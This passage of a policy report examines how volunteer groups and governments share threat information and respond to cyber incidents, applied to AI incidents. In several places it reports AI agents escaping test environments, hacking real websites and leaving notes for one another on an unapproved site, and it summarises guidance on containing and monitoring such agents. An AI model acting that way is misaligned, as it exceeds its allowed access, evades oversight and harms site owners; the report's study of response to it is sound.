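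A group can make different decisions in different ways. Members can decide slow questions together, such as whom to admit and what the group is for, while a named person on duty decides urgent ones, such as whether to send a warning tonight. The Threat Coalition settled on a steering committee of the people who ran each area of work, but only after two months of radical reorganisation. Two months is a long time in an emergency; Conficker's defenders had about nine weeks between setting up their mailing list and the day version C began generating 50,000 domain names.

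The coalition also chose work that suited people who could give only an occasional hour. Volunteers submitted addresses, wrote a weekly advisory and held public meetings. The coalition left the takedown of criminals' servers to others, because each takedown needs someone to pursue it for days. Sophos AI's account comes from the coalition's own founder, who believed a more ambitious plan would have achieved less.

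### Rules for sharing

The most widely used rule is the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that tell recipients how far they may pass information on. A British government security centre devised it in the early 2000s. FIRST, the international forum of response teams, now maintains it and issued the current version in 2022. Whoever shares the information picks the label, and a recipient who wants to share it more widely than the label allows has to ask that person.

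| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Possible use in an AI incident |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody outside the meeting or conversation | The name of a clinic whose records an agent has copied |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | A prompt that still defeats a developer's safeguards |
| TLP:AMBER | Those colleagues, and clients who need to know | Internet addresses from which agents are attacking clients' servers |
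| TLP:GREEN | Others in the same community, but not through public channels | Usernames and phrases that the agents tend to leave behind |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to website owners on blocking the agents |

The labels have no legal force of their own, and a court can still order a member to hand over a document marked red. A group enforces the labels mainly by expelling people who ignore them.

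TLP also covers only who may receive information, not what they may do with it. A member who learns the address of an attacker's server might block it quietly or connect to it out of curiosity, and the connection could alert the attacker. Groups therefore add their own rules. For example, the COVID-19 CTI League told members in *Create a safer cyber space for the medical sector* not to exploit its platform for profit.

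The colour labels do not specify which AI tools members may use with a document, so a group should decide this in advance for each label. A responder who pastes an amber document into a hosted chatbot sends a copy to the chatbot's developer, which might be the company the document is about.

### The CTI League

The CTI League (short for "cyber threat intelligence") was a closed group that grew almost as fast as the open Threat Coalition. Four security professionals at private companies founded it on 14 March 2020 to protect hospitals from hackers during the pandemic. It had over 100 volunteers within a week and over 1,000 within 20 days. In its first report, the CTI League (2020) counted more than 1,400 members in 76 countries by the second half of April.

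The report says that managers vetted every member through a "validation process" but doesn't describe the steps. They must have admitted about 50 people a day in the first three weeks. At that pace, a manager can check an employer and a work address but can hardly call several references, so they probably vetted people by role. Members displayed their employers beside their names so that others knew whom they were talking to.

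The group was large and its members had varied jobs. About 28% worked in threat intelligence, 10% for governments, 7% in health and 6% for national computer emergency teams. This mix made the group useful because a researcher in one country could find a vulnerable hospital server in another, and someone on the same chat platform might know whom to call there.

The League's volunteers could ask for the removal of something harmful, warn the medical sector about it, or pass it to the police or a national emergency team. In about a month they requested the removal of 2,833 items, all but 15 of them malicious domain names. A press summary from the CTI League (2020) describes all 2,833 as items it had "helped lawfully take down". The report's wording, which refers only to requests, is safer because a registrar or hosting company can refuse, and the League did not publish how many agreed.

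The League also found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities at hospitals, other healthcare facilities and their suppliers in over 80 countries. In its first week it told law enforcement agencies about 55 vulnerable servers, 43 of which had known holes in remote-access products from Pulse and Citrix. The report does not include the number of organisations that then fixed their servers, so it does not show how much harm the League prevented.

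On 8 April, 25 days after it was founded, the League added a disinformation team. Some of the material was clearly about health, such as claims that 5G phone equipment spread COVID-19. But the report also lists a gun-rights rally at the Alamo in Texas and Operation Gridlock, a protest in which people blocked streets with their cars. These were political protests against public health rules, not cyberattacks on hospitals.

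The dispute came in November 2023, when Shellenberger, Gutentag and Taibbi (2023) published material from an unnamed whistleblower in *CTIL Files #1*. They portrayed the League as part of a plan by the US and British governments to censor their own citizens. They said members kept a spreadsheet of details from the Twitter profiles of people who had posted an anti-lockdown hashtag, and discussed using fake accounts and infiltrating private groups. The whistleblower said that 12 to 20 active members worked for the FBI or CISA.

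The CTI League replied, apparently within a few weeks, that officials had joined only after the founders set the group up, and that volunteers could do no more than fill in a platform's complaint form. It said hospitals had asked it to form the disinformation team. That team had 400 members, 150 of them active, while the team that looked for vulnerable medical systems had over 900 active members.

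The evidence for government control is weak. The League had publicly reported in April 2020 that about a sixth of its members came from governments and national emergency teams, and CISA's director had announced a partnership. The evidence shows that these members were present and that fake accounts were discussed, but not that the members directed the League or that anyone used the accounts.

The League's defence is also weak in places. Its claim to have focused on "the defense of healthcare alone" is hard to reconcile with the rallies in its own report. *Censorship leaders accuse us of antisemitism*, the accusers' reply in Public, says that the disinformation team moved on to working on political extremism. *CTI League in the Crossfire*, a sympathetic post on the blog Hacking But Legal, asked why anyone would object to volunteers infiltrating the Boogaloo, an extremist movement. There may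 be good reasons to object, and in any case infiltrating an extremist movement is very different from protecting hospitals.

The League's change of scope caused the damage. Few people ask who authorised volunteers to report a fake World Health Organization website, because people generally agree that it should be taken down. They disagree about political speech, and a complaint from a group with FBI members may look official to the company that receives it. The League could have left reports about political speech to a separate body with its own members and published rules. An AI response group would face the same problem if it started by responding to agents that break into servers and later began reporting AI-written political posts.

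The League did not last long at full strength. The latest post listed on its blog is from 2021, when its founder introduced a report on criminal activity against healthcare (Zaidenberg, 2021). In its reply to the accusations, the League said it had "substantially reduced" its operations since the pandemic but still supported some work to protect healthcare. A volunteer group can reasonably shrink when its emergency ends, although hospitals still faced ransomware.

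### Losing the main funder

The Shadowserver Foundation nearly closed in the same month that the League began. For about 15 years it had depended on one company, Cisco, for most of its money and for the data centre that housed its servers. Early in 2020 Cisco told the foundation that it would end this support. Shadowserver had until late May to move its equipment. It appealed for funds, saying it needed about $400,000 within weeks and a further $1.7 million to get through the year.

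The Shadowserver Foundation survived because its free reports had won it many supporters. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, gave $400,000, and the security company Trend Micro pledged $600,000 over three years. Shadowserver later created an alliance of paying partners so that losing any one of them could not shut it down. Creating the alliance before Cisco left would have been better, but donors are rarely quick to support a service that seems fully funded.

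Relying on a government as the sole funder can be just as risky. The US government pays MITRE to run the CVE catalogue of software flaws. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment. Some members of the catalogue's board announced a new foundation to give it a broader base, and the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own database in May.

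The scare showed that finding more funders for one catalogue, which makes it more secure, is a different remedy from starting more independent catalogues, which may defeat the purpose by giving the same flaw different names. Databases of AI incidents already overlap, and would gain more from joint funding than from the addition of another database. A database that depended on one AI developer for funding would also have a conflict of interest, since it might have to record that developer's failures.

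### Volunteers for towns, schools and water utilities

The organisations that volunteer reserves help often have no security staff to carry on the work afterwards. CyberScoop's *Cyber experts call for supercharging volunteer network to protect community organizations* reported that the CyberPeace Institute, a nonprofit, had tracked about 43,000 cyber incidents aimed at 121 civil society organisations between 2023 and 2025. That is about 355 per organisation, so many were presumably minor, but someone still has to identify the serious ones.

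American programmes differ in who volunteers and when they can be called on. Michigan's Cyber Civilian Corps, which dates from 2013, could at first be sent only after the governor declared an emergency, and it went largely unused until a 2017 law relaxed the rule. Wisconsin, Maryland and Ohio have similar reserves. Students in university clinics help local organisations, and company employees help nonprofits through the CyberPeace Builders. Much of the work is basic, such as turning on stronger logins, checking backups and planning whom to call in an emergency.

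Finding volunteers is easier than getting them to the people who need them. *Project Kaleidoscope* (Cleaveland, 2026) puts the number of volunteers these groups have deployed in the thousands. DEF CON Franklin, which places volunteers from the hacker conference with water utilities, attracted about 350 in its first year but began with five utilities. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. Utilities are understandably wary of letting strangers near their controls, and each placement needs an introduction, an agreement and somebody on site with time to help.

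Visits alone may not achieve much either. Cleaveland cites a study in which water utilities with a human coach were three times as likely to finish a security programme as those working alone. Utilities that accept a coach may be more motivated, so coaching may not explain the whole difference, but the finding fits what volunteers report. Organisations that need help often do not know the volunteers exist, and the volunteers do not always know about one another. The Cyber Resilience Corps, which the University of California, Berkeley and the CyberPeace Institute lead, set up a website to connect them.

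### What the 2026 efforts committed

Money for defence grew quickly in 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI built models that could find large numbers of software flaws. Most of the money paid for the use of AI models.

| Effort | Date in 2026 | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | April | Up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations |
| Lightwell (IBM and Red Hat) | May | $5 billion |
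| Project Kaleidoscope (a proposal by Cleaveland) | June | None |
| Fund for open-source security (Anthropic) | August | $35 million |
| Open letter on cyber defence (OpenAI and others) | August | None |
| Subsidised access to Daybreak (OpenAI) | September | $1 billion in access, with a six-month limit |

Project Kaleidoscope is a proposal in an opinion article, with no staff or budget. Cleaveland, who proposed it, runs Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. She is an expert but also an interested party, because she chairs the association of university clinics, one of the groups she wants to expand. Her plan would fund more volunteers, build regional centres that offer low-cost continuing support, and link the volunteers to the centres. It addresses the right shortage, since a town without an IT department can do little with a free subscription to an AI model.

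Open-source projects have a similar shortage of people. Poireault (2026), in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, reports that the number of security reports and enquiries sent to OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. A security chief at the software company Chainguard told him that banks had used AI to find flaws they were "not equipped to fix". Companies and foundations announced at least five coalitions in response between May and July: Lightwell, Chainguard's Athena, the Linux Foundation's Akrites, a financial-sector alliance called OSERA, and NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance.

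Lightwell's $5 billion is by far the largest sum in the table, but its stated mission is to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers. Other users may benefit when Red Hat publishes a fix. For volunteer maintainers, the number of engineers each coalition assigns to write and review fixes is a better measure than its funding. The five coalitions could also send the same overworked maintainer five versions of the same report. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers using the same AI tools were already sending duplicate reports.

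OpenAI published the open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* on 27 August with the backing of more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense*. The number later passed 150. The letter asks governments to fund essential services and AI companies to provide "significant funding" and model access. It does not specify amounts, staff or deadlines, or assign any tasks to volunteer groups.

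The letter is mainly about attackers who use AI and says little about AI agents that go beyond their instructions. It also asks AI companies to make agents' identities traceable, which would help with both problems. If agents had been traceable, DseWiki's moderator would have known whom to contact.

About a week after the letter, OpenAI offered subsidised access to Daybreak for teams that protect water systems, power grids and local governments, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers may also apply, but OpenAI warns in *Apply for Daybreak access credits* that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

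Credits are useful, but recipients cannot use them to hire anyone. They also cost a developer less than their face value, because it charges customers more than it spends on running the model. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations. Its August fund better matched the shortage. SecurityWeek reported that the fund's grants would go to fixing flaws and to building methods that other projects could reuse. Six months is also a short time for a small utility, which may need that long to approve a new supplier.

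### When the members are competitors

A trust group for AI incidents would probably need to include several rival developers, because their models share many flaws and one developer's agents may attack through another's service. It would also need cloud providers, independent evaluators and the owners of affected sites. Security companies were also rivals during Conficker, but in an AI incident the developer whose agents caused the trouble may have both the best evidence of what happened and the most reason to hide it.

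Two separate groups would help. The developer could join the group that stops the incident, which needs the developer's logs and its power to shut down agents. A second group, without the developer, could compare notes on what happened and decide what to publish. The developer would no doubt object to being excluded from these discussions, and it should see the findings in time to correct mistakes.

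Competition law makes companies cautious about joining a trusted group. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

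The suit concerns the pace of development, not the sharing of warnings about attacks. Rivals who agree to produce less can raise prices or deprive customers of better products, but exchanging the address of a malicious server normally does neither. The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

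Reports on a developer's own models are more likely to raise antitrust concerns. An account of why an agent escaped its test environment might reveal how the company trains its models or when it plans to release the next one. If the group then urged every member to delay similar models, the discussion would begin to resemble what the subscribers allege. A group can reduce the risk by keeping prices, release dates and product plans out of its meetings, having an independent body hold the records, and leaving each company to decide for itself what to do about its products. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on which incident details companies may share would probably be enough for most response work.

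### Who controls the responders' tools

Responders increasingly need AI models to read large logs and reverse-engineer malicious code. The same capabilities help attackers, so developers block some requests and relax the limits for people they have vetted. This lets developers influence who can respond well, including to incidents their own models cause.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work, and individuals can apply if they have a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. However, the general-purpose GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its ordinary safeguards for Blue users. Daybreak Red also gives access to specialised hacking models, but only organisations can apply. A volunteer with no suitable employer therefore cannot get the strongest tools through the normal process. Anthropic widened its programme to three levels of access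 in October, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Daybreak's conditions are also a poor fit for outside responders. Users may test or analyse only systems and data that they own or have explicit permission to examine, so a group of outsiders needs the owner's permission before it starts. Users also may not extend their access to outsiders, so one approved member cannot lend the account to the rest of the group. These rules are sensible for a tool that can break into computers. A standard permission form, prepared before an emergency, would save time.

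People can also lose access after being approved. On 19 August 2026, several people who had passed OpenAI's checks found that Daybreak Blue had disappeared from their accounts. They described this in a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had used Daybreak Blue for more than a month and another for a single day. Some said they received no warning.

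OpenAI said it had corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised for the error and called the group "limited" without giving a number. The explanation suggests that the process had approved people it should have checked further, though OpenAI did not say so. Nothing in the thread or the explanation suggests that OpenAI singled out researchers for what they had found.

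OpenAI invited people to apply again but did not promise to restore their access. Several users wrote that the new check rejected them, and one said that three failed attempts had locked their account out of the process. OpenAI's rules allowed no appeal, and its support staff could not change or explain a result. These reports come from the users themselves, and those who regained access had less reason to post. Still, a responder rejected mid-investigation would have lost the tool without knowing why or for how long.

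A government can cause a larger interruption. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company shut the models off for everyone. A group like the CTI League, with members in 76 countries, would have suddenly lost both models. By 21 August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 to defenders again, as its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced.

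A trust group can arrange access to models from at least two developers and keep an open-weight model on its own hardware, where no company can switch it off. The open-weight model may be weaker, but sensitive logs stay inside the group and the model won't start refusing requests because a company has changed its filters. Members should test it on old cases before they need it, since commercial models blocked some of Hugging Face's forensic work during a live intrusion in July.

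## Working with governments

A group of outside responders can set its own rules and find its own tools, but some of what it needs can come only from a state. It needs a named official or a staffed desk that can handle a warning at night. Information has to flow both ways, because people who only send reports can't tell whether their reports were used. Members need legal protection for sharing what they know and for good-faith research. Some steps, such as seizing a server, forcing a company to hand over its logs or making an arrest, require powers that volunteers lack.

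Governments have worked with outsiders in several ways, from listening to them silently to asking them to attack an enemy. None of these arrangements has provided everything on that list.

### Listening without answering

During Conficker, US agencies received the volunteers' findings but sent almost nothing back. Officials often have good reasons for silence, since what they know may be classified or come from a foreign partner, and early disclosure could warn a suspect. But they can confirm that a report has arrived, say whether someone is already working on the problem, and set a date for the next call without revealing secrets. Volunteers who hear nothing may duplicate work and are less likely to report the next time.

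Automating the exchange does not solve this by itself. A 2015 law required the US Department of Homeland Security to run a system for companies and agencies to share technical warnings. The system still worked, but the department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of warnings shared through it had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one major federal contributor had stopped using it.

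### Bringing companies together

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, launched the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) in August 2021. JCDC was meant to let officials and companies plan and respond together, whereas earlier programmes had mostly passed on information. Its first partners included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Verizon. When the Log4Shell software vulnerability became public four months later, CISA used the group to compare what the companies were seeing. In early 2022 the partners prepared a plan for cyberattacks that might accompany a Russian invasion of Ukraine.

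JCDC's ransomware warnings were probably its most useful work with outsiders. Criminals who break into a network often wait hours or days before they encrypt its files. Researchers and security companies that noticed a break-in told JCDC, and CISA's staff found the victim and warned it. CISA counted more than 1,200 such warnings in 2023. The number of attacks prevented would be lower, since some victims would have ignored the warning or caught the intruder anyway. Still, the government gave the warnings a credibility that volunteers lack, because a hospital is more likely to believe a federal agency than a stranger who calls to say that criminals are in its network.

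Criticism of JCDC grew as it added members. It had hundreds of partners within a few years, and some complained that they did not know how CISA chose members or what it expected of them. In 2024 CISA's own advisory committee recommended clearer membership criteria and a tighter focus on operations. Politico reported the same year that some outside experts had stopped contributing, partly because of how CISA ran the group and partly because they feared being drawn into political attacks on the agency.

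CISA then lost about a third of its staff in 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the employee behind the ransomware warnings resigned that December after being ordered to move to another agency. Researchers had been sending that employee tips, and CISA could not transfer their trust to a replacement. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data. He said lower "staffing and dollars" had led CISA to issue fewer alerts and NIST to add context to only some of the software flaws it catalogued. The White House had asked for deeper cuts to CISA.

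A convener's value depends heavily on the people who answer its messages. JCDC gave its partners a known contact and, at its best, shared information with them as well as receiving it. Most independent researchers could only send it tips, because nearly all its partners were organisations.

### Training a reserve before the emergency

Estonia created its reserve after a cyberattack in which it had depended on voluntary help from strangers. In late April 2007 the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Floods of traffic then hit the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers, on and off for about three weeks. The country's computer emergency team was small and only about a year old. It could filter traffic at home but needed network operators abroad to block it closer to its source. According to a 2007 Wired article by Joshua Davis, several internet engineers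 whom those operators already trusted were in Tallinn for a conference in May and vouched for the team's leader. The operators then began acting on his requests.

Some of the Estonian specialists who had helped continued to work together, and in 2011 the government formally made them a unit of the Defence League, the country's volunteer defence force. People usually call the unit the Cyber Defence League. Its members are vetted civilians, many of whom work in banks, telecoms companies and government offices. The state pays for their training and exercises. A 2013 law allows public authorities to call on the Defence League for help with cybersecurity, under the direction of the authority in charge.

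A reserve under official command comes closest to meeting a responder's needs. Members know whom they will work for, can receive sensitive information after vetting, and act under an authority with its own legal powers. In exchange, they give up independence, so they would be badly placed to investigate, for example, a failure in the government's own AI system.

The reserve's achievements are hard to measure because most of its public record consists of exercises. Estonia coped much better in August 2022, when it removed a Soviet tank monument and attackers again flooded public and private websites with traffic. Officials said most people hardly noticed. But by then the country also had a larger paid response team and better commercial protection against such attacks, so the reserve deserves only part of the credit.

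A national reserve may also have fewer people available than its membership suggests. When an attack hits every bank at once, the banks need the same security staff who serve as reservists. This problem would be worse for an AI reserve, because many of the people who understand the most advanced agents work for a handful of developers. In a serious incident, staff at the company responsible would be busy and have a conflict of interest, and staff at its rivals might not be welcome. Retired staff, academics and independent evaluators would be easier to call on, but they would need to have practised with the relevant tools beforehand.

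### Calling volunteers to attack

Ukraine asked volunteers to attack rather than defend. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, announced an "IT army" on Twitter and linked to a Telegram channel where organisers posted targets. The first list named 31 Russian banks, companies and government bodies. The channel gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks, but joining took only a tap, so far fewer people probably took part regularly.

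Most volunteers ran programs that flooded the listed websites with traffic. Stefan Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zurich, concluded in a 2022 study that a smaller in-house team, probably with links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services, carried out more complex operations.

The public attacks caused real but mostly temporary trouble. In May 2022 a flood of traffic disrupted the system that Russian companies must use to register alcohol shipments, and held up deliveries. In June another attack delayed a speech by Vladimir Putin in St Petersburg by more than an hour. Researchers led from the University of Cambridge examined website defacements, common types of flood attack and the IT Army's announcements. They found that interest among low-level hackers surged at the start of the war and faded within weeks, and judged the effect on the war to be minor. Their data would have missed the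 more sophisticated break-ins, so the findings cover the crowd but not the in-house team.

The volunteers took on serious legal risks. Flooding a website with traffic is a crime in many of the countries where they lived, and an invitation from a Ukrainian minister is no defence there. Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities can also lose their protection from attack while they do so. Lawyers disagree about whether blocking a website for a few hours counts as direct participation.

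In October 2023 two advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, Tilman Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published eight rules for civilian hackers in wartime. The rules restate existing law in plain language. Hackers must not direct attacks at civilian targets, and they must do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians when they attack military ones. They must not use tools that spread and do damage indiscriminately, and they must not attack hospitals, humanitarian organisations, or systems that people need to survive. They must not threaten violence to terrorise civilians or incite others to break the rules, and they must comply even if the enemy does not.

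The advisers added four obligations for states. A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions, must not encourage civilians to break the law of war, must try to prevent violations from its territory, and must prosecute war crimes. A spokesperson for the IT Army told the BBC that the group would do its best to follow the rules. Following them would have ruled out some of its earlier targets, such as a register of alcohol shipments, which is hard to justify as a military target.

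A country under invasion may reasonably accept these drawbacks, but they would be much harder to justify in an AI incident. Agents often act from rented cloud servers or from computers they have broken into, so a counterattack could easily damage a bystander's machine and destroy the logs that investigators need. The developer or the cloud provider can usually stop the agents without any attack. That may not be possible when someone is running an open-weight model privately, and the temptation to counterattack will be stronger. But a court order to the hosting company would still be safer than a public list of targets.

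### The US information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects people who share technical warnings with the US government or with one another. The act has the same initials as the agency CISA, and the two can be confused. According to the agency's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), anyone outside the federal government may share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" for a cybersecurity purpose, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it. Regulators may not use what they receive this way for enforcement, and the public cannot obtain it through freedom of information requests. Sharing does not waive legal privilege. The act also protects those who share from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, which matters to a group whose members compete.

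The law protects sharing by individuals as well as companies, so a volunteer can benefit. But it does not permit anyone to enter or damage someone else's computer, and it is not a safe harbour for testing an AI model.

The protection also fits AI incidents only partly, because it covers information about AI only if that information counts as a threat indicator or a defensive measure. The internet addresses from which agents are breaking into servers would almost certainly qualify. A transcript showing why an agent decided to leave its test environment might not, although other developers could learn more from it. Daniel told Roll Call that the current definitions arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should add new ones, for example for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a copy of a model on the original's answers.

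Since the law's original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, Congress has alternated between extending it briefly and letting it lapse. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in September, in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, that a stopgap funding bill had set the latest expiry date at 11 December 2026. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, according to Starks (2026) in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. The House version of the annual defence bill included one, but the Senate version did not.

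On 8 December the House introduced another stopgap, which would fund the government until 19 March and extend the law again. The law's protections had already lapsed a handful of times in two years (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House*). A day earlier the White House had told regulators to find ways to encourage companies to share threat information voluntarily (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). This was four days before the companies' legal protection was due to run out.

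Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has been the obstacle to a long renewal. He wants any such renewal to include a ban on government pressure over speech on social media, and points to CISA's past efforts to influence what platforms removed. The same political dispute drew in the CTI League. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Paul of confusing the 2015 law with the agency. Government pressure on platforms is a fair subject for legislation, but the 2015 law deals with technical warnings, and letting it lapse does not limit that pressure. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so the committee's leadership will change.

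Sharing has continued in the meantime. Daniel had not seen "too much change" among existing participants, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. Newcomers matter particularly for AI because many organisations that would need to share, such as small developers and evaluators, have never belonged to a cyber threat group. One of Peters's bills would make the protections retroactive, which would help people who shared during a gap but do less for those whose lawyers had told them to wait.

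### The first AI arrangements

The United States has begun to adapt these arrangements to AI, so far with voluntary measures and plans.

| Arrangement | Date | Main audience | What an unaffiliated volunteer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC's AI playbook | January 2025 | JCDC partners | Email a report, with no promise of a reply |
| AI information-sharing centre | Proposed July 2025 | Critical infrastructure sectors | No role in the proposal |
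| NIST's two workstreams | Outlined May 2026 | Response teams, developers and users | Comment on the work |
| Joint guidance on control incidents | October 2026 | Organisations that train or test agents | Write to a developer's reporting channel, if it has opened one |

CISA wrote the playbook to help companies report attacks involving AI systems through JCDC. The playbook's checklist has nine headings, from how somebody first noticed the problem to who may be responsible. It covers details that an ordinary incident form would miss, such as the model's version, any outside systems the model could reach, and the hostile prompt and the answer it produced. CISA checks the information it receives, removes identifying details and adds context. It may then warn victims, pass the information to other governments or companies, or work with partners against the attacker's servers. CISA encourages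 partners to report early and welcomes incomplete reports.

CISA kept the playbook's scope narrow by excluding "AI safety topics", by which it meant risks to life, health, property or the environment, as well as questions of fairness. The playbook therefore covers reporting a stolen model to JCDC, but not a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. Agents that go beyond their task do not fit clearly under either security or safety. The playbook's definition of an AI cybersecurity incident, which Raunak and Cihon quoted in their slides, requires danger to an AI system, a system that it enables or creates, or information stored on either. DseWiki was none of these. Its moderator could have sent an email anyway, or reported an ordinary cyber incident, but the AI checklist was not written for someone in that position.

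The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed the information-sharing centre as an AI version of the industry centres that banks and other sectors already have. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with NIST's AI centre and the national cyber director, and it would share information about threats to AI security among critical infrastructure sectors. Existing centres mostly admit organisations, and many charge fees, so a centre built on that model would leave out most volunteers unless it created a free category for them. It would also need dependable funding; the centre that serves US state and local governments began charging for membership in 2025 after its federal money ended.

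The same plan called for NIST to include AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits", the portable gear that teams take to a victim's site. Raunak and Cihon outlined two workstreams in May. The first will update existing cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI systems. The second will produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety, so it could cover harms that the JCDC playbook leaves out.

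More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere attended the workshop, according to NIST. The speakers on attacks against AI came from companies such as CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services. NIST's presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguished two activities that people often confuse. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Under this definition, outsiders clearly belong in information sharing, even if only companies have a duty to report. NIST has since listed incident information sharing among its areas for future work, which is an opportunity to include outside responders explicitly.

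### What the October guidance recommends

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published joint guidance on agents that go beyond their task. According to Johnson, it followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations or websites. The guidance sets out ten practices in five stages. The right-hand column of the table is an assessment of what each stage could mean for people outside the company.

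| Stage | Practices | Possible benefit to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls; prepare staff and the organisation | Fewer escapes, and an address to write to |
| Detect | Watch for unexpected activity; test and protect the monitors | The developer may notice before a stranger does |
| Respond | Collect, keep and analyse evidence; limit and shut down the activity | The harm stops sooner, and logs survive |
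| Recover | Check and strengthen containment before restarting agents | Less chance of a second incident |
| Report | Coordinate with affected parties; notify government; share information publicly | Victims get a warning and others can look for the same signs |

Much of the detail is about preparation. The agencies advise developers to give agents only the access they need, state the limits of each task clearly, and restrict network connections to an approved list where possible. Developers should also discard test systems after one use, keep agents from communicating outside intended channels, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in security settings. These measures would have made the DseWiki episode much less likely, since the agents there left notes for one another on a site nobody had approved for the purpose.

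One recommendation that directly concerns outside responders is that developers should create inbound channels for reports of control incidents and information from affected third parties. For a channel to work, someone must read it even at weekends, be able to identify the company's own agents from a stranger's description, and have the authority to stop a test. The channel should also accept uncertain reports, because a website owner can rarely prove whose agents are involved.

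The main weakness of having one channel per company is that the person reporting an incident may not know whose agents are involved. DseWiki's moderator would have had to guess which developer to contact, and a company that received a report about someone else's agents would not have been obliged to pass it on. With a shared coordination centre, such as the one Longpre and colleagues proposed, the moderator would not have had to guess.

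Coordination with affected parties is the practice OpenAI most plainly failed to follow in the DseWiki case, although the guidance did not yet exist. If OpenAI had contacted the site's host early, the host would have known which dates and internet addresses to look for.

Notifying the government can be complicated because several offices may have an interest. Hugging Face notified the FBI in July. CISA takes voluntary reports of cyber incidents, and in November it expanded its form to record attackers' methods using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the federal rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report incidents was still awaiting White House review. ATT&CK is well suited to describing how an agent broke into a server, but less suited to recording that nobody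 told the agent to do so, which is what makes the event a control incident.

Sharing information publicly helps volunteers most. The people who traced OpenAI's agents to other websites could start only once they had names and phrases to search for. A developer can usually publish these, along with the dates, without revealing how its model works or identifying a victim. Waiting for a complete explanation would delay information that other website owners can use immediately.

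### Who is left out

All ten practices are voluntary. They are primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and may also apply to those that deploy such agents, but NSA's announcement encourages every organisation using AI to adopt them. A victim cannot require a developer to follow them, and an unaffiliated volunteer has no role beyond sending a report.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argued on 3 December that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". Parnes co-founded Mitiga, which sells incident response services, and so stands to gain if potential victims decide they need their own help, but the criticism is partly right. The agencies provided for victims in part, by including the inbound channel and coordination with affected parties, but they wrote for the organisations whose agents cause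 incidents. A small business whose server an agent has entered needs different advice on which logs to save, whom to call and what it can reasonably ask the developer for. Volunteer groups could write a short guide of this kind without anyone's permission.

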